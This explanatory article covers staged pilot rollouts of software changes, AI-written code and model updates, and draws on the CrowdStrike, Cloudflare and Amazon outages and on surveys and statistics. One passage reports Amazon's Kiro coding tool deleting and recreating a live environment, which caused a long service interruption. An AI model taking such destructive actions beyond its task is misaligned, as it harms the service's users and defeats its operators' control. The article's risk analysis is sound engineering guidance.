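# Staged Pilot Deployment of AI-Written Code and Model Updates

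## What a staged pilot is

In a staged pilot, the operator releases a software change to a small share of machines or users first, compares them with those still on the old version, and then either widens the release or undoes it. Engineers usually call this canarying, after the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas. The practice is routine at large internet companies. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system at Google that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day in this way.

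### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The worldwide computer outage of 19 July 2024 began with a release that had no stages. CrowdStrike, a security company, makes the Falcon sensor, a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC the company sent out a small file of new detection rules for Windows, and machines that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed. They were repaired by hand at first, and automated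 repair began only on 22 July, according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), a CrowdStrike executive's written statement to Congress.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a small mismatch. The definition of a new type of rule listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch had been in service since February without doing harm, because every earlier rule of that type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the July rules required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st entry, ran past the end of its list, and crashed Windows. A fault like this, which sits in a running system and does nothing until particular conditions occur, is called a latent defect.

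CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither practice applied to detection rules, because the company classed them as configuration rather than code. Adam Meyers told a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that the company sent out 10 to 12 detection-rule updates a day, each to all customers in one session (*An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

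The sixth finding in CrowdStrike's root-cause report is that every new set of rules should go out in a staged rollout. Rules that pass a canary test now move through successively wider "rings" of machines. CrowdStrike waits and gathers measurements after each expansion, and pulls the rules back if problems appear. Customers can take new rules early, take them at general release, delay them or refuse them. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), published the same day as the full report, lists the new ring process as complete.

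A staged rollout would almost certainly have caught the July fault. Machines with the file crashed at the next routine message between Windows processes, so the fault appeared quickly and in normal use. If the first ring had been CrowdStrike's own Windows computers, the fault would probably have shown up before the file reached any customer. If the first ring had instead been 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would still have crashed, which is a good reason to put the company's own machines first.

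A pilot tests only the conditions that occur while it runs, so it misses some failures. In the same case, the sensor version with the miscount had gone through the full staged release in February without problems, because no rule yet used the 21st field. Four sets of rules then worked in production during March and April.

### The parts of a pilot

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide to running large services, defines a canary as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, together with an evaluation that helps the operator decide whether to continue the release.

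A staged pilot deploys a change to only some machines or users, called the pilot group or canary. The control group is made up of comparable machines or users still on the old version. Both groups run at the same time, so a busy hour or a network fault should affect both, and a difference between them is more likely to come from the change.

A staged pilot is also time-limited. A release proceeds in stages, each with a fixed share of machines or users and a decision at its end. The time a stage must run before that decision is called its bake time. Graphite's *how amazon deploys code* quotes Amazon as saying that its typical pipeline waits at least one hour after a change reaches its first "box" (a single server, for instance) and at least 12 hours after the first group of regions. The pipeline can also wait for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, because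 an hour in which nobody uses the changed code gives no evidence about whether it works.

A pilot differs from a slow release because it includes an evaluation. The evaluation consists of health checks, which are automatic rules that each turn a measurement of the pilot group into a pass or a fail. In the system that Davidovič and Beyer describe, a check uses a statistical test to compare the same measurement, such as the crash rate, in both groups. One failed check fails the whole evaluation. Most of the measurements are routine. For example, CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes software that automatically sets up alerts for each running service, based on measures such as excessive restarts, memory use and slow responses.

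If a check fails, the operator usually performs a rollback, which returns the machines or users to the previous version. A feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off for chosen users without a new release, can be quicker. The operator installs the code everywhere with the flag off, then turns it on for 1% of users, then for more. If problems appear, the operator turns the flag off, which requires no rollback, according to *implement change*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

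Shadow traffic lets an operator test a new version on real requests before any user depends on it. The operator copies live requests to the new version and discards its answers, while the old version keeps serving users. Google calls this teeing and warns that the two versions can still interfere with each other. If they share a cache (a store of recent answers), the new version may look faster than it is because it reuses answers the old version has just stored.

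### One patch, five stages

Suppose a service has 10,000 machines and answers a billion requests a day, or 100,000 per machine. Each machine opens a new connection to a shared database for every request and closes it afterwards. A language model has written a patch that keeps connections open and reuses them, which should make answers faster. The patch passes its tests, and a human reviewer sees nothing wrong with it. It then goes out as follows.

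| Stage | Machines with the patch | Requests a day through it | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 million | Roll back if these machines crash or fail requests more often than the control group; otherwise go to 5% |
| 5% | 500 | 50 million | Roll back if answers are slower or memory use keeps climbing; otherwise go to 25% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 250 million | Stop if the database is near its limits; otherwise go to 50% |
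| 50% | 5,000 | 500 million | Give up the control group, or hold here and watch for longer |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 billion | Retire the old version, or roll everything back |

Suppose that the patch causes one request in five to fail, and that the operator needs half an hour to notice and undo it. If the patch is released to all machines at once, about 4.2 million requests fail, compared with about 42,000 in the 1% stage. The fault is also harder to notice in the 1% stage, because the error rate of the whole service rises by only 0.2 percentage points, and an operator who watches the total may well miss it. The operator therefore has to measure each version separately, which shows a 20% failure rate among the 100 patched machines.

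The decisions differ from stage to stage because the operator knows more each time. At 1%, the operator knows almost nothing about how the patch behaves, and Google recommends watching for the most obvious signs of trouble with a group this small, such as crashes and failed requests. At 5%, there is enough traffic to look for subtler signs. Performance problems typically appear only under heavy load, so this stage should include the busiest hours of the day.

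The decision at the 25% stage depends on fixed limits for the database, regardless of how the patched and unpatched machines compare. All 10,000 machines use the same database, so if the patched ones hold too many connections open, the unpatched ones suffer too, and comparing the two groups may show nothing. Google likewise advises using absolute measures alongside the comparison wherever the two groups share equipment.

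When a rollout moves from 50% to 100%, the operator permanently loses the control group and can only compare this week with last week. Google considers that comparison risky because time itself is one of the largest sources of change in any measurement. A Monday, for example, is busier than a Sunday regardless of what was released. The 50% stage therefore deserves more patience than it seems to need after the release has passed three earlier stages. At 100%, the operator still has to decide when to retire the old version, because a rollback remains quick until then.

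### Why tests leave faults behind

A staged pilot is needed because tests before release find many faults but not all of them. Google's *Testing for Reliability* explains that a test that passes both before and after a change shows that the two versions are equivalent in one specific area, which reduces the uncertainty about the rest without removing it. A pilot is no substitute for tests, and Davidovič and Beyer say outright that canarying should not replace tests or monitoring.

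Real data is the hardest thing to supply, as the CrowdStrike case shows. The company tested the new rule type with an automated set of 12 cases under all supported versions of Windows, and later with a stress test on a variety of systems and workloads. An engineer had chosen the rules for the automated cases by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field of every one. The validator, a separate program that inspected each new file of rules before release, was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. Several layers of checking therefore missed the same fault, and more cases of the same sort would not have exposed it.

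Load is hard to imitate because artificial requests, however many a team sends, do a poor job of putting the system into the states it reaches in service, such as when caches are half full and users are partway through a task. Google grants that these requests do a good job of running most of the code. In the invented service, a load test might send a million identical requests through the patch in ten minutes without producing a connection that has sat idle overnight. If the patch mishandles idle connections, the test would miss the bug and users would be the first to encounter it.

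A test environment also usually has stand-ins for the other systems a service depends on, which behave as their developers expected the originals to behave. Using the originals can be worse. Google gives the example of a billing system, where artificial load might lead card companies to charge actual customers. Teams sensibly leave code paths that call such systems out of their load tests, so those paths reach production with less testing than the rest.

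### Pilots, A/B tests and test environments

A test environment is a separate copy of the service without users. Faults there harm no one, so it is the right place to find the obvious ones, but it only shows a team how the copy behaves. A pilot runs in production on real requests, so any faults it finds affect real users. Shadow traffic falls between the two because the requests are real but no user receives the answers.

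A staged pilot is easier to confuse with an A/B test, partly because Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". Both give two groups different versions and compare the results. But an A/B test usually means an experiment to learn which version of a feature users prefer. For example, a shop might show half its visitors a new checkout page and count purchases. The team hopes for a difference, and if none appears, the test has given them no reason to adopt the new page.

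A pilot checks whether a change does harm, not whether it brings an improvement. Davidovič and Beyer phrase the question as "Is the canary meaningfully worse?", and they remark that they hope to see little difference in most of their comparisons. The connection patch passes if the patched machines do no worse than the others, even if they do no better. Health checks can't show whether the patch was worth writing. Passing an A/B test also doesn't show that a change would pass a pilot, or the reverse. A checkout page may increase purchases in an A/B test while the code behind it slowly uses up memory, and a page that runs perfectly may drive customers away.

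### AI-written code and model updates

The procedure described so far is the same whether a person or an AI made the change. The CrowdStrike release was not an AI's decision, as Meyers testified when the committee's chairman asked. AI can be involved in two ways. The change may be AI-written code, which is code that a language model produced wholly or mostly, whether or not a person reviewed it. The connection patch is an example, and once it is running it can fail in any of the ways that human code fails. Or the change may be a model update, which is a change to an AI model already in service. It may alter the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives with every request), or the software and hardware that run it. The same stages and groups apply to a model update, but the health checks are harder to write because a model can give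 worse answers while every machine stays up and every request succeeds.

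## Which AI-made changes need a pilot

Someone has to sort changes before any pilot begins, based on how much harm a change could do, how easily the operator could undo it, and how well anyone understands it. If every change went through five stages, correcting a spelling mistake would take days. But an operator who skipped the stages whenever a change looked minor would eventually repeat CrowdStrike's mistake with its detection rules.

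### Sorting changes by risk

The harm a change can do depends on what it can reach, which engineers call its blast radius, and has little to do with how long the change is. In the invented service, a one-line change to the number of database connections each machine may open could stop all 10,000 machines, while a 2,000-line rewrite of a report that five employees read can't do much harm.

Some changes can be fully undone. Rolling back the connection patch, for example, returns its machines to their previous state. But rolling back a patch that deletes old records or charges customers' cards doesn't restore the records or refund the charges. A pilot still limits the damage to 1% of the records, but someone should review such a change much more carefully before the pilot starts.

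Whoever wrote a piece of code could usually guess how it might fail and where to look when it did, but with AI-written code there may be no such person. In a survey described in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), engineering leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 67.5% of the changes people made together with an AI came from contributors who did not own the code. Those contributors also got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A change that nobody understands should have a smaller first stage and a longer bake time, because the operator can't predict which measurement will go wrong.

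A bad answer on any one of these three points is enough to require a pilot. The one-line connection limit is easy to understand and easy to undo, but it still needs a pilot because it can take down everything.

Whether an AI wrote a change matters mainly because it affects how well people understand the change, so it is not on the list. At some companies AI now writes nearly all changes, so a rule to pilot only AI-written ones would exclude almost nothing. A better default is to pilot every change that reaches production, with a few exemptions such as documentation. Google's practice suggests that automatic evaluation makes this practical, though changes may have to queue.

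### How AI-written code behaves in production

The strongest evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Most of the researchers work at Carnegie Mellon or Stanford, and the company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025, and about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

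The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly over the same period. If AI-written code had been breaking things far more often, that share should have risen. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts miss many defects and incidents. They also found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8 times, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones.

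If the failure rate stays the same, more changes mean more failures. In the same estimates, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, and the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests. Suppose the team behind the invented service used to ship 100 changes a week and had to undo two of them. At 310 changes a week and the same rate, it has to undo about six. These extra failures are reason enough to pilot AI-written code, even if it is as good as human code.

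Other studies are less favourable to AI-written code, and most come from companies that sell products to address the problems they report. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 470 pull requests and reported up to 2.74 times as many security vulnerabilities in the AI-written ones. The study counted weaknesses in submitted code, so it does not show how many would have harmed anyone. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, used telemetry (records that development tools produce automatically) from about 22,000 developers. Its data include bugs and incidents after code is merged, which revert counts measure least well, and both rose along with AI use.

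Google's DORA team studies how organisations deliver software and surveys technology professionals every year. Its 2024 report linked AI adoption to a 7.2% drop in delivery stability, roughly a measure of how rarely releases fail or need urgent repair, according to HashiCorp's *AI is making developers faster, but at a cost*. The report also linked adoption to small gains in code quality and review speed. Nearly 5,000 people answered the 2025 survey, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) cites that survey as showing a rise in instability of almost 10%, but Lightrun sells debugging tools and is paraphrasing DORA's result.

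New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 engineering leaders for *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026). Most rated AI-generated code above human code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents once it shipped. About 62% said their teams ship such code without checking it line by line. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports from the same study that AI-generated code introduces close to twice as many critical runtime problems as human code that a colleague has reviewed. Because the study surveyed leaders, that ratio is presumably an estimate rather than a count.

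The 35% figure comes from Undo, a debugging company, which surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that 81% of them had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and that 79% said their releases came no faster than before AI. In Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*, the figure in the title comes from a survey of 500 engineers and leaders done for Qodo, which is also a vendor.

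### Why the surveys do not settle the cause

A large company could reach a figure like 81% with code of any origin, so the figure alone doesn't show that AI-written code is more likely to cause incidents. Suppose one change in 10,000 causes an incident, whoever writes it, and a company ships 20,000 AI-written changes in six months. The chance of at least one incident from those changes is about 86%, and it would be the same if people had written them. A useful comparison needs the number of incidents per change for AI-written and human-written changes of a similar kind. Asking whether a company has had any incident doesn't provide that number.

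The word "linked" can also mislead. Where AI writes 90% of the changes, it will write about 90% of the faulty ones even if its changes are no more likely to be faulty than the staff's. The leaders who answer such surveys are also recalling incidents they may not have investigated themselves.

Telemetry doesn't depend on memory, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Companies that adopt AI heavily often ship more, start new projects and cut staff in the same months, and any of these could raise the number of incidents. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents because of job cuts, which Amazon disputed. If job cuts did raise incidents there, a chart of incidents against AI use would make AI look responsible for the increase. AI-written code can also look better than it is if safer changes are more likely to get the AI label, which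 He et al. warn may have happened at their company.

A trial that randomly assigned similar tasks to AI and to people, then tracked the code in production, would come much closer to an answer. An operator with a pilot system can get a partial answer with less effort by recording who or what wrote each change, its size and the system it touched, then comparing how often AI-written and human changes fail their health checks. This comparison would be imperfect because people would still choose which tasks to give the model, but it would use data from the operator's own code.

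### The Amazon dispute of March 2026

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, which the company blamed on a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then described a briefing note for a meeting of retail engineers on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In it, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI was removed from the note before the meeting, citing the Financial Times, which had seen both versions.

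Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It said that in that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The Register noted in *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* that Amazon did not release data that would let anyone check its account.

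The two accounts contradict each other less than the headlines did. An engineer who takes a chatbot's advice and types the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. The briefing also covered incidents since the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply dealt with outages in a single week. But the note and the denial conflict directly on the sign-off rule. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, later described a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. This doesn't quite settle whether there was a rule aimed at AI users, because a rule for everyone who changes those systems could exist without one.

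Whichever side one believes, the dispute is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code. It is better evidence about how well errors were contained, because Amazon wrote that its systems had let one team's error "have broader impact than it should have". A staged pilot is meant to prevent that, and it would have worked the same way whether the bad advice came from an AI tool or a colleague.

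### Sign-off or pilot

The reported sign-off rule and a staged pilot both check an AI's output before it reaches all users. Sign-off happens before any user is exposed, and it can catch faults that a pilot would probably miss. For example, an experienced reviewer might spot a security hole in the login code, but health checks would not reveal it unless an attacker happened to find it during the pilot.

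It is also the only protection when an AI tool acts directly on a live system. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its Kiro coding tool make certain changes, and the tool's approach was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to calculate their costs. Amazon called it an extremely limited event, affecting one service in parts of mainland China. There was no release to stage, so the useful time for a human decision was before the deletion.

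Sign-off is weak because senior attention doesn't grow with the model's output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The study's breakdown by seniority includes 163 engineers below senior level and 181 at or above it. If the company had adopted the rule in Treadwell's note, and each junior engineer opened 44 pull requests a month, 90% of them AI-written, each senior engineer would have received about 36 sign-off requests a month. The median reviewer there left written comments on about three reviews a month, both before and after AI, so most of the 36 sign-offs would probably be approvals without comment.

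*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other ones, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A few very prolific contributors probably account for it, so a company could sensibly have a senior engineer review their work first.

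Pilots scale more easily than human review because machines do the comparing. They also test the code against the real database and real users, which a reviewer can't do. When a rollback can fully reverse a change, a pilot is more useful than sign-off, and adding a rushed sign-off helps little. When a change destroys data or weakens security, a reviewer should sign off before the pilot begins. If every AI-assisted change needs sign-off, reviewers will mostly be approving changes that a pilot would have handled.

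### What differs when a model writes the code

AI-written changes are also larger. He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 as AI use spread. After the mandate, the median was 66 lines for AI-written pull requests and 41 for the others. Larger changes make pilot failures harder to diagnose, because a failed health check shows only that something in the change is wrong, and somebody then has to find it. Kalache (2025), in *From Vibes to Outages*, likewise complains that large batches of changes are harder to debug. The remedy is to ask the model for several small patches and pilot them separately, though this makes the queue longer.

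The model often writes the tests as well. LeadDev's *AI coding made us faster. Why did incidents increase?* (2026) calls this a self-grading loop, because the model is checking its own assumptions. Suppose the connection patch relies on the database never closing an idle connection. The stand-in database that the model builds for its tests would probably never close one either, so the patch would pass every test. People can make the same mistake, as the designers of CrowdStrike's validator did, but it becomes routine when a model produces code and tests in one go.

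Passing tests of this kind is therefore a poor reason to shorten a pilot. The real database closes idle connections, so a pilot that includes an idle night would show the fault. A second set of tests, written by somebody who has read the specification but not the code, would also help.

Models also lack information that is not in the code. Spiros Xanthos, who runs Resolve AI, said in IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* that experienced developers build up an intuition for how a live system behaves, while models mostly work from the code. A developer on the invented service might remember that the database slows down during Monday's backups. If nobody wrote that down, the model can't account for it, so the pilot should include a Monday.

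### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Changes that nobody thinks of as releases are the most likely to skip a pilot. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 because of a change to database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). No code had changed on the machines that handle web traffic.

A program queried that database every five minutes to build a file of features, the traits a model uses to judge whether a visitor is a human or a bot. After the permissions change, the query returned many features twice. The software on Cloudflare's machines used about 60 features and had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file. Visitors to customers' sites began to see error pages at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic did not return to normal until 14:30.

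Cloudflare had staged the permissions change, updating the database one part at a time. But the file went to the whole network within minutes, whichever part of the database had produced it, so a pilot on some database servers could affect the entire network. The updated servers were healthy, so comparing them with those not yet updated would have shown nothing wrong. The machines that crashed had no control group, because they had all received the same file.

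The partial rollout even made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database the query ran on, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. Engineers at first suspected an attack.

Cloudflare needed to pilot the file. A stage can be very short when the likely failure is immediate, which addresses the objection that such data must go out fast because attackers change their methods quickly. CrowdStrike could have raised the same objection about its detection rules. In the invented service, 100 machines handle about 7,000 requests a minute. If they loaded each new file one minute before the rest, a file that crashed the programs reading it would not reach the other machines, and the delay would hardly help an attacker.

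Cloudflare has since built a system that releases configuration in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback, as it already did for software. Its machines now also keep the old file if they can't read a new one. The company expects that the system would now catch the November change before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. The company's estimate is plausible because the crash followed directly from loading the file.

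Deciding whether a change needs a pilot requires tracing where its output goes. A permissions change on a few database servers can be a large risk if other programs read from those servers and many machines read what those programs write.

### One mistake in many services

Cloudflare had a second global outage on 5 December 2025. It traced both outages to the same error, code that assumed its input would always be valid, although the faulty code was in a different programming language each time. Cloudflare does not attribute either piece of code to an AI, and human engineers also repeat each other's habits, but a model could repeat a mistake more consistently. If engineers in 20 teams ask the same model for the same kind of patch, they may well get the same flaw 20 times. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, but the possibility changes how much assurance a successful pilot provides.

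Suppose a model adds connection reuse to 20 services, and there is a 5% chance that its method has a fault that makes the services fail whenever the database restarts for maintenance, which happens in one week out of four. Each service runs a one-week pilot. If the 20 patches had separate faults, each with a 5% chance, about one service would be faulty on average. With a shared method, the average is still one, but there is a 95% chance that no service is faulty and a 5% chance that all 20 are. In the second case, all 20 would fail on the same night.

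If all 20 pilots run in the same week and all pass, the risk falls from 5% to about 3.8%, the same as after a single pass, because the database either restarted for every service that week or for none. An operator who treated the pilots as independent evidence would calculate that a faulty method had only a 0.3% chance of passing all 20 (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times), and would wrongly put the remaining risk at about 0.02%.

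The operator should stagger such pilots. If five services start in each of four successive weeks, one group's pilot is certain to include the restart. The operator should also record which changes came from the same model and the same request, so that a failed health check in one service halts the related changes everywhere. The shared flaw then becomes slightly useful, because an operator who finds it in one service knows to check the other 19.

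Automatic review can have the same weakness. Cloudflare now has AI reviewers check all its code against a common set of rules, including one against the Rust shortcut that caused the November crash. That should remove this mistake from every service, but a mistake the rules don't cover could also pass review in every service, so the pilots still have to differ from one another.

### Matching the pilot to the change

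| Kind of change | Kind of pilot |
|---|---|
| Documentation, or an internal tool with few users | None; release it and keep the old version |
| Small code change that someone understands and can undo | Ordinary stages, starting at 1% |
| Large AI-written change that nobody has read closely | Shadow traffic, then a small first stage with a long bake time |
| Change to a shared database or to anything many programs read | Ordinary stages, plus fixed limits on the shared system and a separate pilot for its output |
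| Configuration or generated data that must travel fast | Stages of minutes, on machines that keep the last good file |
| The same AI-written pattern in many services | Pilots in different weeks; one failure halts them all |
| Deletion, payment or another change that a rollback can't reverse | Senior sign-off first, then the smallest possible first stage |
| Model update | Ordinary stages, plus checks on the quality of the answers |

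## Choosing who gets the change first, how many and for how long

A health check can't detect a fault until the fault occurs, so the right size and length for a pilot depend on how rare a fault the operator hopes to find. The choice of machines and users matters just as much, because some faults occur only on particular machines or for particular users.

### The chance of meeting a fault

Suppose that a fault makes each request fail with probability p, independently of every other request. One request succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n requests all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting the fault at least once is therefore

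1 − (1 − p)^n

The number of requests, n, that gives a 95% chance satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a 99% chance, the 3 becomes 4.6.

On the invented service, a 1% pilot handles 10 million requests a day and a 10% pilot handles 100 million.

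| Fault occurs in one request in | Requests for a 95% chance | Time at 1% | Time at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 minutes | Under half a minute |
| 1 million | 3 million | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| 100 million | 300 million | 30 days | 3 days |
| 10 billion | 30 billion | 8 years | 300 days |

A one-in-a-million fault should occur about 10 times a day in the 1% pilot, and the chance of a full day without one is about 1 in 22,000. A one-in-100-million fault has only about a 10% chance of occurring on the pilot's first day, but it would cause 10 failures a day once the change reached every machine.

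Few operators would hold a release at 1% for 30 days, and they don't need to, because requests from every stage count toward the total. One day each at 1%, 5% and 25% gives 310 million requests, enough for a 95% chance of encountering the one-in-100-million fault. The 1% stage is meant to catch common faults while few requests are exposed to them, and rarer faults tend to appear in later stages.

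The rule also works in reverse, when a pilot ends without a failure. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the result for small medical trials. If none of n patients suffers a given harm, the highest rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. They warn against concluding from a small trial without incidents that a treatment is harmless. Likewise, a day without failures at 1% suggests that fewer than 3 requests in 10 million fail, but on the full service that rate would still mean up to 300 failures a day.

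These figures give the chance that a fault occurs. Noticing the fault among the errors that every service already has takes more requests.

For AI models, the chance of failure also varies from one request to the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers safely throughout a small beta test, then reveals dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. The paper's method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of those probabilities. The paper reports useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. If that held at the invented service's scale, one day at 1% of traffic could support a forecast for about ten days of full traffic.

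### When more requests do not help

Real requests are not independent. Suppose the connection patch crashes only on one type of hardware, which 50 of the 10,000 machines have. A random pilot group of 100 machines has about a 60% chance of including none of those 50. Such a group could run for a year and serve billions of requests without triggering the crash.

The rule of three still works if the operator counts machines instead of requests. Only 0.5% of the machines have the hardware, so a random group needs about 600 machines for a 95% chance of including at least one that has it. It is much easier to deliberately include one of the 50 machines with that hardware in the pilot.

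The same problem arises with users, because observations from the same user are correlated, as Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) point out in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, which describes a release system at Uber. If a fault depends on a customer's saved settings, it may recur on every request from that customer and never on anyone else's. A million requests from 1,000 customers then provide only 1,000 separate chances to find the fault. For a setting that one customer in 1,000 uses, the pilot needs about 3,000 customers, however many requests each one makes.

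### Choosing the machines and users

Random selection protects against an operator's habits, such as always choosing the newest machines, but it can by chance leave out rare types. A sensible pilot group is mostly random, with a few machines added so that every important hardware type, region, customer type and configuration appears at least once.

The operator usually can't cover every combination. Four hardware types, five regions, three customer types and two configurations make 120 combinations, but the 1% pilot has only 100 machines. It's easy to include each type, region and configuration at least once, but a fault that occurs only with a particular hardware type in a particular region may still go undetected until a later stage.

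Including a single machine of a rare type also doesn't test that type thoroughly. It is enough to reveal an immediate crash, but not a rare one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies within subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. A single machine of the rare type handles 100,000 requests a day. If none of those requests fails, the failure rate on that hardware is probably below 3 in 100,000. That assurance is 100 times weaker than the one for the whole pilot group.

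Piloting in a single region is convenient because operators can often send its traffic elsewhere if something goes wrong, but its customers share a language, payment methods and a daily timetable. Zhao and colleagues warn that releasing a feature to all cities after an experiment in a couple of them is risky, because the experiment may under-represent some of the people who then receive the feature.

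The operator also has to decide whether to select machines or customers. Suppose the service has 10 million customers who each make 100 requests a day, and requests go to machines at random. With 100 pilot machines, about 63% of customers send at least one request to the new version each day. This tests the patch on a wide variety of customers, but a bad patch inconveniences many of them a little. If the operator instead uses a feature flag to choose 1% of customers, a bad patch reaches only 100,000 people, though it may disrupt their use of the service all day.

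Selecting machines can also make the comparison less reliable. Google gives the example of a client whose first request goes to the pilot group and whose second goes to the control group. If the response to the first request changes the second, the new version also affects the control group's behaviour. For a change that might corrupt data, selecting customers is usually better, because the operator then knows whose data to check.

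Staff and volunteers are good first users because they complain quickly and losing them does less harm to the business, but they are not typical users. Staff tend to have recent computers, fast connections and accounts with little history, and they know how to work around a broken page. Volunteers who ask for early versions are often enthusiasts with up-to-date software. Both groups could miss a fault that affects only customers with ten years of saved records. A good week among staff therefore shows only that the change isn't obviously broken, so the 1% stage should still run for its full length.

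The control group needs the same mix as the pilot group, including the rare hardware. CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, also starts new control machines on the old version at the same time as the pilot machines. This makes the comparison fairer because newly started machines differ from long-running ones in memory use and cache contents.

Zhao and colleagues also keep the two groups the same size and leave everyone else out of the analysis. This avoids Simpson's paradox, in which combining results from unequal groups creates a false difference. Suppose the control group is everyone without the change, and traffic is the same on both days of a release. On the first day, the pilot covers 1% of users, and one request in 1,000 fails in both groups. On the second day, it covers 50%, and a network problem makes two requests in 1,000 fail in both groups. Over the two days, the pilot group's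 failure rate is about 2.0 per 1,000 and the control group's is about 1.3, because almost all the pilot's requests came on the second day. The change appears to have raised failures by half, although it had no effect. The two rates would match if the groups were the same size each day.

### How large each stage should be

The harm a stage could do limits how large it should be. Google starts from an error budget, the amount of failure an operator will accept over a given period, and assumes the worst case, in which the new version fails every request. Suppose the invented service promises that 99.99% of requests will succeed. Its 30-day budget is 3 million failures. If a patch fails every request it receives for half an hour before rollback, a 1% stage uses about 7% of that budget, and a 10% stage uses about 69%.

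Google's guidance calls for a pilot large and long enough to represent the whole service, with more traffic when requests are varied than when they are uniform. It gives no standard percentages.

Uber's example schedule releases a feature to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with one day for each stage. Zhao and colleagues compared this kind of fixed schedule with two that adapt to the results. One makes each stage large enough to collect the data needed to detect a given level of harm. The other widens the release as fast as it can while keeping the probability of an unacceptable loss below a limit, such as a 10% chance of losing orders from more than a set number of users.

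They tested the methods on data from a real release that had done no harm, and simulated 200 releases for each test. To imitate a faulty feature, they shifted the pilot group's results by 5% on average.

| Schedule | Average time to detect the fault | Faulty releases that exceeded the tolerable loss | Average time to release a harmless feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 58 hours | 12% | 67 hours |
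| Fixed: 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% | 52 hours | 22% | 63 hours |
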